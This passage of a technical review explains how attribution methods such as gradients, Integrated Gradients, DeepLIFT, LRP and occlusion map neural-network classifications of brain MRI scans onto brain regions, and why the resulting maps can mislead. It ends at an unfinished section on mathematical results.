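# Attributing a neural network's classification of brain scans to brain regions, and how reliable the attributions are

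## Brain scans, classifiers and the two questions asked of a brain map

Researchers in neuroscience and medicine train neural networks to classify brain scans, for instance to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, or to identify whether the person in the scanner was looking at a face or a tool. A trained network returns a label, usually with a probability, but no reasons. To look for the reasons, researchers compute an *attribution map*, an image that scores each part of the scan for its contribution to the prediction, and lay it over the brain. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, define it as an array with the same dimensions as the input, and note that others call it a saliency map or a heatmap.

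Some researchers want such a map to learn about a disease. Others want to check whether the network relies on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in this dataset but isn't the biological effect of interest. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give an example in which attribution maps showed that networks detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart more than on the lungs. In the same chapter, they call the field immature and its benchmarks inconclusive, but still recommend computing at least one map for any classifier.

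### What goes into the classifier

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) records signals from hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and turns them into a three-dimensional image made up of *voxels*, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A typical voxel measures about 1 mm along each side in a structural scan and about 3 mm in a functional one, according to Burgos (2023), in *Neuroimaging in Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*.

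Structural MRI shows anatomy. Machine-learning studies of brain disorders most often use T1-weighted images, taken with a scanner setting that shows the shrinkage of brain tissue in dementia. Another setting, T2-FLAIR, brings out lesions such as those of multiple sclerosis. With either setting, the classifier receives one static 3D image per scan.

Functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly over time. When a brain region becomes active, the oxygen content of the blood there changes, and haemoglobin with oxygen has different magnetic properties from haemoglobin without it. The scanner detects this difference as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, producing a series of measurements for each voxel while the person rests or does a task. Researchers can condense a task recording before giving it to a network. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses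 with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) fitted a statistical model to each recording and used networks to classify the resulting brain maps. Each map represented one trial, such as a block in which a volunteer tapped the fingers of the left hand or moved the tongue.

Researchers more often convert resting scans to *functional connectivity* before classifying them. They divide the brain into regions using a standard atlas, average the BOLD signal within each region, and correlate each region's average with every other's. The regions are the nodes of a graph and the correlations are its edges. *From scales to circuits*, a 2025 study of patients with disorders of consciousness, used an atlas of 116 regions, which gives 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 edges. An attribution map for such a classifier scores edges, so to assess a region the researcher has to combine the scores of the 115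 edges that meet there. The scores also don't show the direction of the effect. In an autism study that Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues review, the investigators could identify the connections that mattered to their network but could not tell whether they were unusually weak or strong.

Software first prepares the images. *Registration* moves and warps each brain image so that a given voxel lies in roughly the same anatomical place in every person. Without this step, averaging attribution maps over a group would make little sense. *Skull stripping* removes everything outside the brain, though noise in the scan can make the software remove too much or too little.

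### Training, and testing on held-out people

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. During training, a program runs scans through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the network may label the training scans almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the scans contain information about the labels. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a model with many weights can reach high accuracy on its training data even when the brain responses contain no such information.

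The remedy is to test on data not used in training. Thomas and colleagues set aside every fifth person in each dataset and trained on the rest. Splitting by person matters because each volunteer contributes many trials. A split by trial would put scans of the same brain in both the training and test sets, so the test would no longer measure how well the network classifies scans from new people.

Success on held-out data shows that the scans contain information about the label in a form that this classifier can use. Whether it shows more depends on how different the test data were. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a classifier that learns to tell brain responses to one picture of a cat from responses to one picture of a dog. If it works on new responses to the same two pictures, that shows only that the pictures produce different activity, which would be true even of the retina. To claim that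 a brain region distinguishes cats from dogs, the experimenter must test with other cats and other dogs. Held-out data can also fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. If the patients in a dataset went through one scanner and the healthy volunteers through another, the held-out people will show the same difference, so the test will not expose the problem. Accuracy is also a single number for the whole scan and does not indicate where the information lies, which is why researchers turn to maps.

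### Encoding models and decoding models

Long before they used neural networks, imaging researchers mapped the brain by analyzing one voxel at a time. In this classical method, the researcher regresses each voxel's signal on the experimental condition with a *general linear model* and tests whether the effect differs from zero. *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience* (Bzdok, 2017) describes this "mass-univariate" analysis as the dominant approach since functional imaging began. It normally uses all the available subjects, with no held-out group, and relies on a significance test.

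Such an analysis is an *encoding model*, a model that predicts brain data from a label or stimulus. Write $x$ for the list of voxel values in one scan and $y$ for the label. A linear encoding model is then

$$x = a\,y + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and $a$ holds one number per voxel, the strength and sign with which the label shows up there. A *decoding model* runs the other way and predicts the label from the brain data. In the linear case it is a weighted sum over all voxels,

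$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}x,$$

and a picture of $w$ laid over the brain is a *weight map*. A neural network that classifies scans is a decoding model too, with a nonlinear function in place of the weighted sum. The difference between encoding and decoding is one of direction and has nothing to do with how carefully anyone tests the model: *From Contrasts to Representations*, a 2026 review, describes encoding models that researchers fit voxel by voxel and then score on held-out recordings.

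Decoding became popular because it can find information that testing each voxel separately misses. Noise tends to be correlated across voxels, and a model that uses many voxels at once can subtract some of it. Information about the label may also be spread over a pattern in which no single voxel stands out. Bzdok traces much of the field's interest to a 2001 study by Haxby and colleagues of the ventral temporal cortex, which responds to objects. Their analysis of patterns across voxels gave evidence against the common assumption that certain responses there were specific to faces.

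However, the weights in a decoding model are harder to interpret. A non-zero entry in $a$ means that the voxel's signal varies with the label. An entry in $w$ depends on every other voxel in the model, so a voxel with no information about the label can receive a large weight if it helps cancel noise in other voxels.

### Which inputs the network uses, and where the brain carries information

People who look at an attribution map may want to know which inputs the network uses to reach its prediction, or where in the brain there is information about the disease or mental state. These two questions are easy to confuse, and much of the trouble with attribution maps comes from confusing them.

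Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish the two questions using two examples. The first is a brain-computer interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate by decoding a mental state from recordings of brain activity. Its designers care about accuracy, so the decoder ought to give a large weight to a sensor that picks up only interference if that sensor helps to clean the signal. The second example is a surgeon, who needs to know, "Where can a surgeon cut, without damaging a certain brain function?" A surgeon who took the decoder's weights for a map of the function could remove unrelated tissue because its weight was large, or miss the relevant tissue because its weight was small. Haufe and colleagues see no general reason why a model built for the interface should also serve the surgeon,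 and they add that nonlinear models have the same difficulty.

The second of those errors can occur without interference. A classifier for Alzheimer's disease may reach its best performance using only a few regions of the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that other regions may also be diseased, even though the network can classify scans without using them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when two voxels are about equally informative, the fitting procedure may select one and drop the other. So a blank area on the map is poor evidence that the area is healthy, even when the map is correct about the network.

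Surgeons need to know more than the answer to either question. A region can carry information about a mental state without being necessary for it, so even a correct map of where the information lies would not establish what happens when the tissue is removed.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the argument to machine learning in general. A developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs only a list of the inputs that the model uses. A physician who worries that a model relies on a confounded measurement needs to know how that measurement relates to the disease, which depends on how the data arose and can't be recovered from the network's weights alone. According to them, most attribution methods try to identify the inputs a model uses, but people use the results to draw conclusions about how those inputs relate to the disease.

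The choice of method may also depend on the question. Thomas and colleagues compared several methods on networks trained with functional MRI. To understand the network's decision process, they recommend methods that compare the input with a neutral reference or that pass the prediction backwards through the layers. To study the link between brain activity and mental state, they recommend methods based on how sensitive the output is to each voxel.

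### Validation without an answer key

A researcher can check a classifier's predictions against the diagnoses, but has no comparable list of what the trained network relied on. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, regard that knowledge as inherently unavailable for complex models. They illustrate the problem with a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Two attribution methods gave the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, more importance in patients with multiple sclerosis than in matched controls. Two other methods gave them less, even though the network and the scans were the same.

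Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two accounts cannot both be true. That seems right if all four methods measure the same thing, but they may not. How strongly the output would react to a change in a voxel is a different quantity from how much the voxel contributed to the present output. In practice, this distinction doesn't help the reader of a single published map, who cannot tell from the image which case applies. Nor can the reader tell a wrong map from a correct map of a network that has learned a shortcut, since both highlight places that make no anatomical sense.

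Studies often judge maps by three standards. One is *faithfulness*, sometimes called fidelity, which is how well a map reflects what the network uses. The common test is to delete or obscure the highest-scoring voxels and see whether accuracy falls. This test addresses only the question about the network. As Haufe, Wilming and colleagues stress, deleting a voxel that cancels noise also lowers accuracy, so a map can pass the test while highlighting places that carry no information about the disease.

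*Plausibility* is how well a map agrees with what people already believe about the brain or the disease. Many studies have relied on it, often judging it by eye. It is a loose standard because an author can nearly always find some paper that supports the map, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note. They advise comparing the map with established clinical references. An expert can also wrongly reject a correct map because the network has found a real pattern that nobody knew about. Thomas and colleagues measured plausibility by comparing each map with a general linear model of the same kind of data. But a general linear model is an encoding analysis that examines each voxel separately, so the map of a network that uses joint patterns across voxels would score badly even if it described the network well.

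*Localisation* is how well a map falls inside the *ground truth*, a region known, independently of the attribution method, to carry the predictive signal. Siegel and colleagues measure it mainly by relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that lies inside the region. A map with 30 of its 100 units of score inside has an accuracy of 0.3. They also count how often a method identifies the correct region and how often it gives high scores to regions outside it. These figures are meaningful only if the signal is confined to the region, which no one can guarantee for an actual disease.

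Studies therefore use different substitutes for the missing ground truth. Mathematical work uses models simple enough to solve exactly. In simulations, the experimenter plants the signal, and in some studies of real scans, the label comes from a measurement of one known region. Other researchers delete voxels or randomise the network's weights, compare maps with the known anatomy of a disease, or retrain the network and rescan the same people to see whether they get the same map. A few vary the preprocessing to find out whether an accurate network relies on a misleading cue.

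## How an attribution map is computed

### One weight per voxel

The simplest neural network that can classify a brain scan has no hidden layers. For each class $c$ it computes a score

$$S_c(x) = b_c + \sum_i w_{ic}\,x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of voxel $i$, $w_{ic}$ is the weight between that voxel and the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. A last step, the *softmax*, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gotsopoulos, Saarimäki and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of importance extraction methods in neural network based fMRI classification*, trained such a network on functional MRI to tell whether a volunteer had watched a disgusting, frightening, happy, sad or neutral film clip. Their scans had 28,586 voxels, so five classes required 142,930 weights, each of which belonged to one place in the brain.

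Each class has its own weight map, which is the same for every scan. Multiplying each weight by the voxel's value gives a second map, $w_{ic}x_i$, which differs from scan to scan. These products are the terms of the sum above, so they show exactly how much each voxel contributes to the scan's score. Gotsopoulos and colleagues also made a third map by removing one voxel at a time and recording how much the output changed. Setting a voxel to zero changes the raw score by exactly $w_{ic}x_i$, so the third map differed from the second only because they measured the change after the softmax.

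An input's weight and the product of its weight and value can rank inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The second investment has the larger weight, but if someone puts 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the first contributes 10,500 and the second only 1,000. Ancona and colleagues call the weight a *local* attribution, because it describes the effect of a small change in the input, and the product a *global* one, because it describes the effect of the input having its actual value rather than zero.

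Both maps correctly describe this network, but they don't show where the information is in the brain, because a large weight may serve only to cancel noise. For linear models, a formula converts the weight map into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal is present in each voxel.

### From weights to gradients

Most networks for brain scans have *convolutional* layers, whose weights don't belong to places. Such a layer slides a small block of weights, a *kernel*, over the whole scan and computes at each position $p$

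$$A^k_p = g\Big(b^k + \sum_m w^k_m\,x_{p+m}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the positions inside kernel $k$ and $g$ is a nonlinear function, usually the *rectified linear unit*, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The resulting activation map $A^k$ records where in the scan the kernel's pattern occurs. To classify finger, toe and tongue movements, Thomas and colleagues used eight kernels of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels per layer. The first layer therefore had 8 × 27 = 216 weights for the entire brain, and it applied the same 216 to the motor cortex and to the cerebellum. A plot of them would show what kind of local pattern the layer detects, but not where that pattern affected the decision.

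Deeper kernels act on the outputs of earlier kernels after a nonlinear step, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that plotting the deeper kernels' weights can mislead. They describe one exception, a network for electrical recordings from the scalp. Its first kernels span all 64 electrodes at a single time point, so each weight belongs to one electrode.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, recovered something like a weight map by approximating the network near one particular image $x_0$:

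$$S_c(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The vector $w$ is the *gradient*. Its entry for voxel $i$ is the rate at which the score would change if that voxel alone became slightly brighter. Software computes it with the same backward pass used in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pass continues down to the input. A network with ReLUs consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the gradient is the weight vector of the piece on which the scan lies. Another patient's scan may lie on a different piece and get a different map. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry, which ranks voxels by how much the score changes but discards whether it rises or falls.

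Gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, investigated this by changing a photograph by amounts too small for a person to see. The network gave the correct label throughout, but the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe the same effect in consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, where the gradient changed much faster than the prediction. They note that in the worst case the number of jumps in the gradient grows exponentially with the network's depth.

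The gradient also falls to zero when the score levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This effect, called *saturation*, can leave a map blank at the region responsible for the classification.

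### Modified gradients

*SmoothGrad* deals with the specks by averaging. A program adds random noise to the scan $n$ times, computes a gradient map each time, and takes the mean:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here and below, $f$ is the network's output for the class in question and $R_i$ is the attribution of voxel $i$. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the image's intensity range worked best and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged this by eye, but a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate, and they leave open the possibility that the scattered pixels do matter to the network. Thomas and colleagues also used 50 samples but averaged absolute values, so a gradient that flips between +1 and −1 averages to 1 instead of 0. Noise can also push intensities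 outside the range of valid images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces up to 12.62% of the remaining speckle to such samples.

*Input times gradient* carries the product map over to deep networks:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

A map of the gradient multiplied by the input usually looks sharper than the gradient alone, though Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A voxel with the value zero always scores zero. If black is stored as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball. The same problem may affect T1-weighted brain scans, where fluid is dark. A network could recognise dementia from enlarged ventricles, and the fluid inside them would still score near zero.

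Like the gradient alone, the product of gradient and input is affected by saturation, and it can also jump when the input barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. The attribution is 0 just below $x = 10$ and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output there is still close to 0.

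*Guided backpropagation*, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, changes the backward pass at each ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was active for this scan. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the arriving signal be positive. If $A$ is the unit's activation and $R'$ the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal that continues downwards is

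$$R = \mathbf{1}[A > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R' > 0]\cdot R',$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting pictures are cleaner, but the rule discards every path on which a unit lowers the score. Shrikumar and colleagues object that it can therefore miss inputs that count against a class. It can even miss inputs that count in favour, if they work by switching off a unit that counts against.

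*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass before it reaches the scan. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where each activation map $A^k$ still has a spatial layout. The program averages the gradient over the $D$ positions of each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_d}, \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

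Grad-CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the scan. The enlarged map has smooth, connected blobs, but much of that smoothness comes from interpolation. One of Thomas and colleagues' networks has four layers that each keep every second position. With 2 mm voxels, neighbouring values in its last layer are 16 voxels, or 32 mm, apart. A map this coarse can't separate the hippocampus from the amygdala in front of it. *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the enlarged map by the guided-backpropagation map to regain detail, but it also has the defects of guided backpropagation.

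### Comparing the scan with a baseline

Saturation arises because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the scan. *Integrated Gradients* instead starts from a *baseline* $\bar{x}$, a reference input, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the scan:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

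In practice a program computes the gradient at a few dozen or a few hundred evenly spaced points and takes the mean. The attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, the difference between the output for the scan and the output for the baseline. This property is called *completeness*, and it lets the user check the arithmetic by comparing the sum with the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference, and they advise using more points if it is further off.

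They derived the method from *axioms*, formal properties that they thought any attribution should have. For example, an input that doesn't affect the network's output should get zero, and two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same map. They also argued that no other method satisfies the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and proves four new characterisations from different sets of axioms. These results cover how to divide up a difference once the user has chosen a baseline, but not which baseline to choose.

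Choosing a baseline is awkward for a brain scan. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a score near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image for photographs. In the task maps of Thomas and colleagues, zero means no response relative to the periods when the volunteer looked at a cross. An all-zero structural scan, however, has no brain in it. The network has never seen such an input, so its output there could be anything, and the points on the line between this baseline and the real scan are dimmed brains that it hasn't seen either. An average scan is more realistic, but it changes the question to how this person differs from the average, and its score may be well above zero if the average includes patients. Thomas and colleagues averaged two maps, one computed from an all-zero baseline and the other from the average input.

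*DeepLIFT* makes a similar comparison without following the line. The program runs the network once on the scan and once on the baseline and records the activation of every unit. It then goes backwards through the network with *multipliers* in place of gradients. For a linear step the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU with input $z$ on the scan and $\bar{z}$ on the baseline, the "Rescale" rule uses the average slope between the two:

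$$m = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}} .$$

The total multiplier $m_i$ for voxel $i$ is the product of the multipliers along each path from the voxel to the output, summed over all paths. The voxel's attribution is $R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,m_i$. Ancona and colleagues found that this method approximates Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests and needs only one backward pass. The approximation was poor in networks that multiply activations with one another, where the attributions no longer add up to the difference in output.

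DeepLIFT's attributions also depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that give the same output for every input, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

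The baseline matters as much for DeepLIFT as for Integrated Gradients. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinear steps. *DeepLIFT SHAP* depends less on any single baseline because it averages attributions over many. Thomas and colleagues used 50 brain maps drawn at random from their data as baselines. The averaged attributions approximate *Shapley values*, a concept from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the effect of adding that input, averaged over all the orders in which one could add the inputs.

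### Passing relevance backwards

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to hand down through the layers. The output unit starts with *relevance* equal to its score. Each unit $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

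Constants aside, the total stays the same from layer to layer. Samek and colleagues compare this with the conservation of current in an electrical circuit.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. Researchers have proposed several variants to prevent this, and the choice of variant can change the map a lot. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 receives contributions of 4.0 from one voxel and −3.9 from another. In the table, $z^+$ stands for the positive contributions and $z^-$ for the negative ones.

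| Rule | Share of voxel $i$ | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (basic) | $z_i / \sum z$ | 240 | −234 | 6 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | $z_i / (\sum z + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\sum z)$ | 120 | −117 | 3 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | $(z_i + \gamma z_i^+) / \sum (z + \gamma z^+)$ | 27.3 | −21.3 | 6 |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | $(1+\beta)\,z_i^+/\sum z^+ - \beta\,z_i^-/\sum z^-$ | 12 | −6 | 6 |
| LRP-β, β = 0 | as above | 6 | 0 | 6 |

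The ε rule limits how large the relevance values become but loses some relevance during propagation. The γ rule gives more weight to positive contributions, and the β rule handles positive and negative ones separately. With β = 0, the second voxel disappears from the map even though it almost cancelled the first voxel's contribution. Thomas and colleagues used the basic rule for the output layer and the γ rule with γ = 0.25 for the convolutional layers.

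Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's ε rule gives the same result as input times gradient in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Agreement between the two maps in such a network is therefore not independent evidence for either. On a standard image network, Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP maps per second, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

### Covering parts of the scan

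*Occlusion* needs no access to the inside of the network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of a photograph and watched how the classifier's output changed. If $x_{\setminus P}$ is the scan with patch $P$ replaced by a neutral value, the attribution of the patch is

$$R_P = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus P}).$$

The program repeats this for every position of the patch. This is slow because, with single-voxel patches, a scan of the size Gotsopoulos and colleagues used would need 28,586 runs of the network.

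The map depends on the patch size. In a photograph that Ancona and colleagues tested, only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues explain that a very small patch can't cover a meaningful pattern, while a very large one is no longer local. The map also depends on the replacement value. A scan with a grey cube in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone.

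Some Alzheimer's researchers have therefore adapted the method to brains. Several groups covered whole atlas regions instead of cubes, and one of these groups, Rieke and colleagues, reported a less scattered map. Nigri and colleagues developed a *swap test* (described in Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*). To explain a patient's scan, the program replaces one patch of a healthy person's scan with the patient's, which is possible because the scans are registered, and records how the output changes. It averages the result over several healthy people.

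### Two regions, either of which is enough

A small example shows how far correct calculations can differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amount of tissue loss in the left and right hippocampus, from 0 for none to 1 for severe, and suppose that a network's score for Alzheimer's disease is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The score is 0 for a healthy person and 1 for a patient with severe loss on one or both sides. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this form to show how gradients and single-input occlusion fail. For the patient at $(1, 1)$, the two regions always get equal attributions, but the size of those attributions depends on the method.

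| Method | Score of each region |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 |
| LRP, any rule in the table above | 0 |
| Occlusion of one region | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.5 |
| Swap into a healthy scan | 1 |

The gradient is zero because $1 - x_1 - x_2 = -1$, so the ReLU is off and a small change in either region doesn't change the score. Covering one region doesn't change it either, because $f(0, 1)$ is still 1, but covering both lowers it from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients integrates the gradient along the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope with respect to each region is 1 while $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 afterwards, so each integral is 0.5 and the two add up to the full difference of 1. SmoothGrad is above zero only to the extent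 that the noise moves the scan to where the slope is 1. LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant 1, because the hidden unit is off and contributes nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP, like DeepLIFT, gets past flat stretches by taking large steps, but it doesn't in this example.

It seems plausible that a real network would treat the two hippocampi like this when a disease damages both and each carries much the same information, but this needs to be tested by experiment. A gradient map could then be blank at both hippocampi even though the network relied only on them. A researcher who covered one atlas region at a time would also wrongly conclude that neither hippocampus mattered, but could discover the mistake by covering both at once.

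The score of 0.5 also doesn't mean that the output would fall by half without the region. A network that averaged the two sides, $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, would get the same Integrated Gradients map, but removing one region from its input would halve its output. Other networks need both regions, such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1, 3)$, with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first region, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, and acknowledge that theirs doesn't address interactions between inputs.

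Integrated Gradients can lose its advantage over the gradient, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is an average scan with values $(0.5, 0.5)$, perhaps because the dataset contains many patients, its score is already 1. The scan being explained has the same score, so Integrated Gradients gives 0 to both regions. Averaging the maps from the zero and average baselines, as Thomas and colleagues did, would give 0.25 to each.

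### Reading attention weights

Some networks compute something that looks like an attribution map as part of their normal operation. A *transformer* divides the scan into patches or atlas regions and represents each as a list of numbers. In every *attention* layer, each item $i$ collects information from all the items $j$:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})},$$

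where the network computes $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the items with learned weights, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one for each $i$. To make a map, a researcher typically takes the weights with which a summary item collects information from the regions and paints them onto the brain. Graph networks with attention do much the same with connectivity data, except that each region collects only from the regions to which it has an edge.

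Attention-based models are still uncommon in imaging. Of the 75 studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, five used them, while 15 used Grad-CAM or a related method. Attention weights can show a doctor where to look. In a study that Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues review, Fu and colleagues built a classifier of CT (X-ray) brain scans that weights first the slices and then the pixels within them, and used the weights to pick out the five most suspicious slices.

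An attention weight is an incomplete attribution. It gives the share of $v_j$ that enters the sum, but if $v_j$ is close to zero, or later layers don't use it, even a weight of 0.9 contributes little or nothing to the prediction. The weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that information can reach the output by routes other than attention, such as the memory of a recurrent network. Researchers can compute gradient-based maps for these models instead, though attention layers multiply activations with one another, which is the kind of operation DeepLIFT failed on. Samek and colleagues note that general methods need adapting for graph networks, because the connections enter at every layer, not just the first.

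### From voxel scores to a claim about regions

Papers usually report that the network relied on a particular brain region, such as the hippocampus, rather than reporting raw voxel scores. Researchers make several decisions to get from the scores to that claim.

The first is how to treat the sign. Absolute values make sense for a gradient if its sign varies with context. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which may be darker or lighter than its background. But absolute values merge evidence for the class with evidence against it, which is why Ancona and colleagues left plain gradient maps out of their comparison. Keeping the sign can also cause problems. In photographs of the retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside. Adding these up over a lesion could give a total near zero even though the network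 had detected the lesion.

Smoothing has a similar effect because it averages neighbouring voxels. It makes maps from different people easier to compare, but it can also spread a high score into an adjacent structure. Thomas and colleagues smoothed each person's maps with a kernel 5 mm wide before the group analysis.

A threshold then removes the low scores. If the rule is to keep the top 5% of voxels, every map will have highlighted voxels, even the map of a network that has learned nothing. Gotsopoulos and colleagues set the threshold by shuffling the labels, retraining the network and recomputing the map 1,000 times. They count a voxel only if its score exceeds what training on shuffled labels produces at that voxel.

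When maps are averaged over people, a scan that the network classifies with great confidence may have larger attributions throughout and so dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues corrected for this one step earlier, when combining each person's trials, by including the sum of each trial's map as a variable. An average can also differ from every individual map. If the network relies on the left hippocampus in half the patients and the right in the other half, the group map shows both.

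Finally, the researcher combines the voxels' attribution scores within each atlas region. At this step, a region's size can determine its rank. The regions and scores in this table are invented.

| Region | Voxels | Score per voxel | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | +0.010 | 5 | 5 | 0.010 |
| B | 8,000 | +0.002 | 16 | 16 | 0.002 |
| C | 4,000 | half +0.006, half −0.006 | 0 | 24 | 0.006 |

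In the same voxel map, region A ranks first by mean, B by signed sum and C by absolute sum. The ranking also depends on the atlas. If another atlas divides B into four equal parts, each part has a signed sum of 4, and A then ranks first by signed sum as well.

None of these summaries is correct for every purpose. With Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, the signed sums over all regions add up to the difference in the network's output between scan and baseline, so each region's sum is its share of that difference. A large region may have a large share simply because it has many voxels. The mean shows how concentrated the attribution is and better suits a small structure such as the hippocampus, but a few extreme voxels can dominate it in a very small region. Absolute sums increase with both region size and noise, since random positive and negative scores no longer cancel. Occlusion scores shouldn't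 be added up, because regions can have a different effect when covered together. In the two-region example, each region scores 0 alone, but the pair scores 1. To measure a region by occlusion, the researcher has to cover the whole region at once.

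## Mathematical results: why a large weight need not mark an informative region

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all start from the trained network. Even when calculated exactly, their maps can highlight a region that holds no information about the label. A one-layer model with two inputs is enough to show this and can be solved by hand.

### Two channels, one signal

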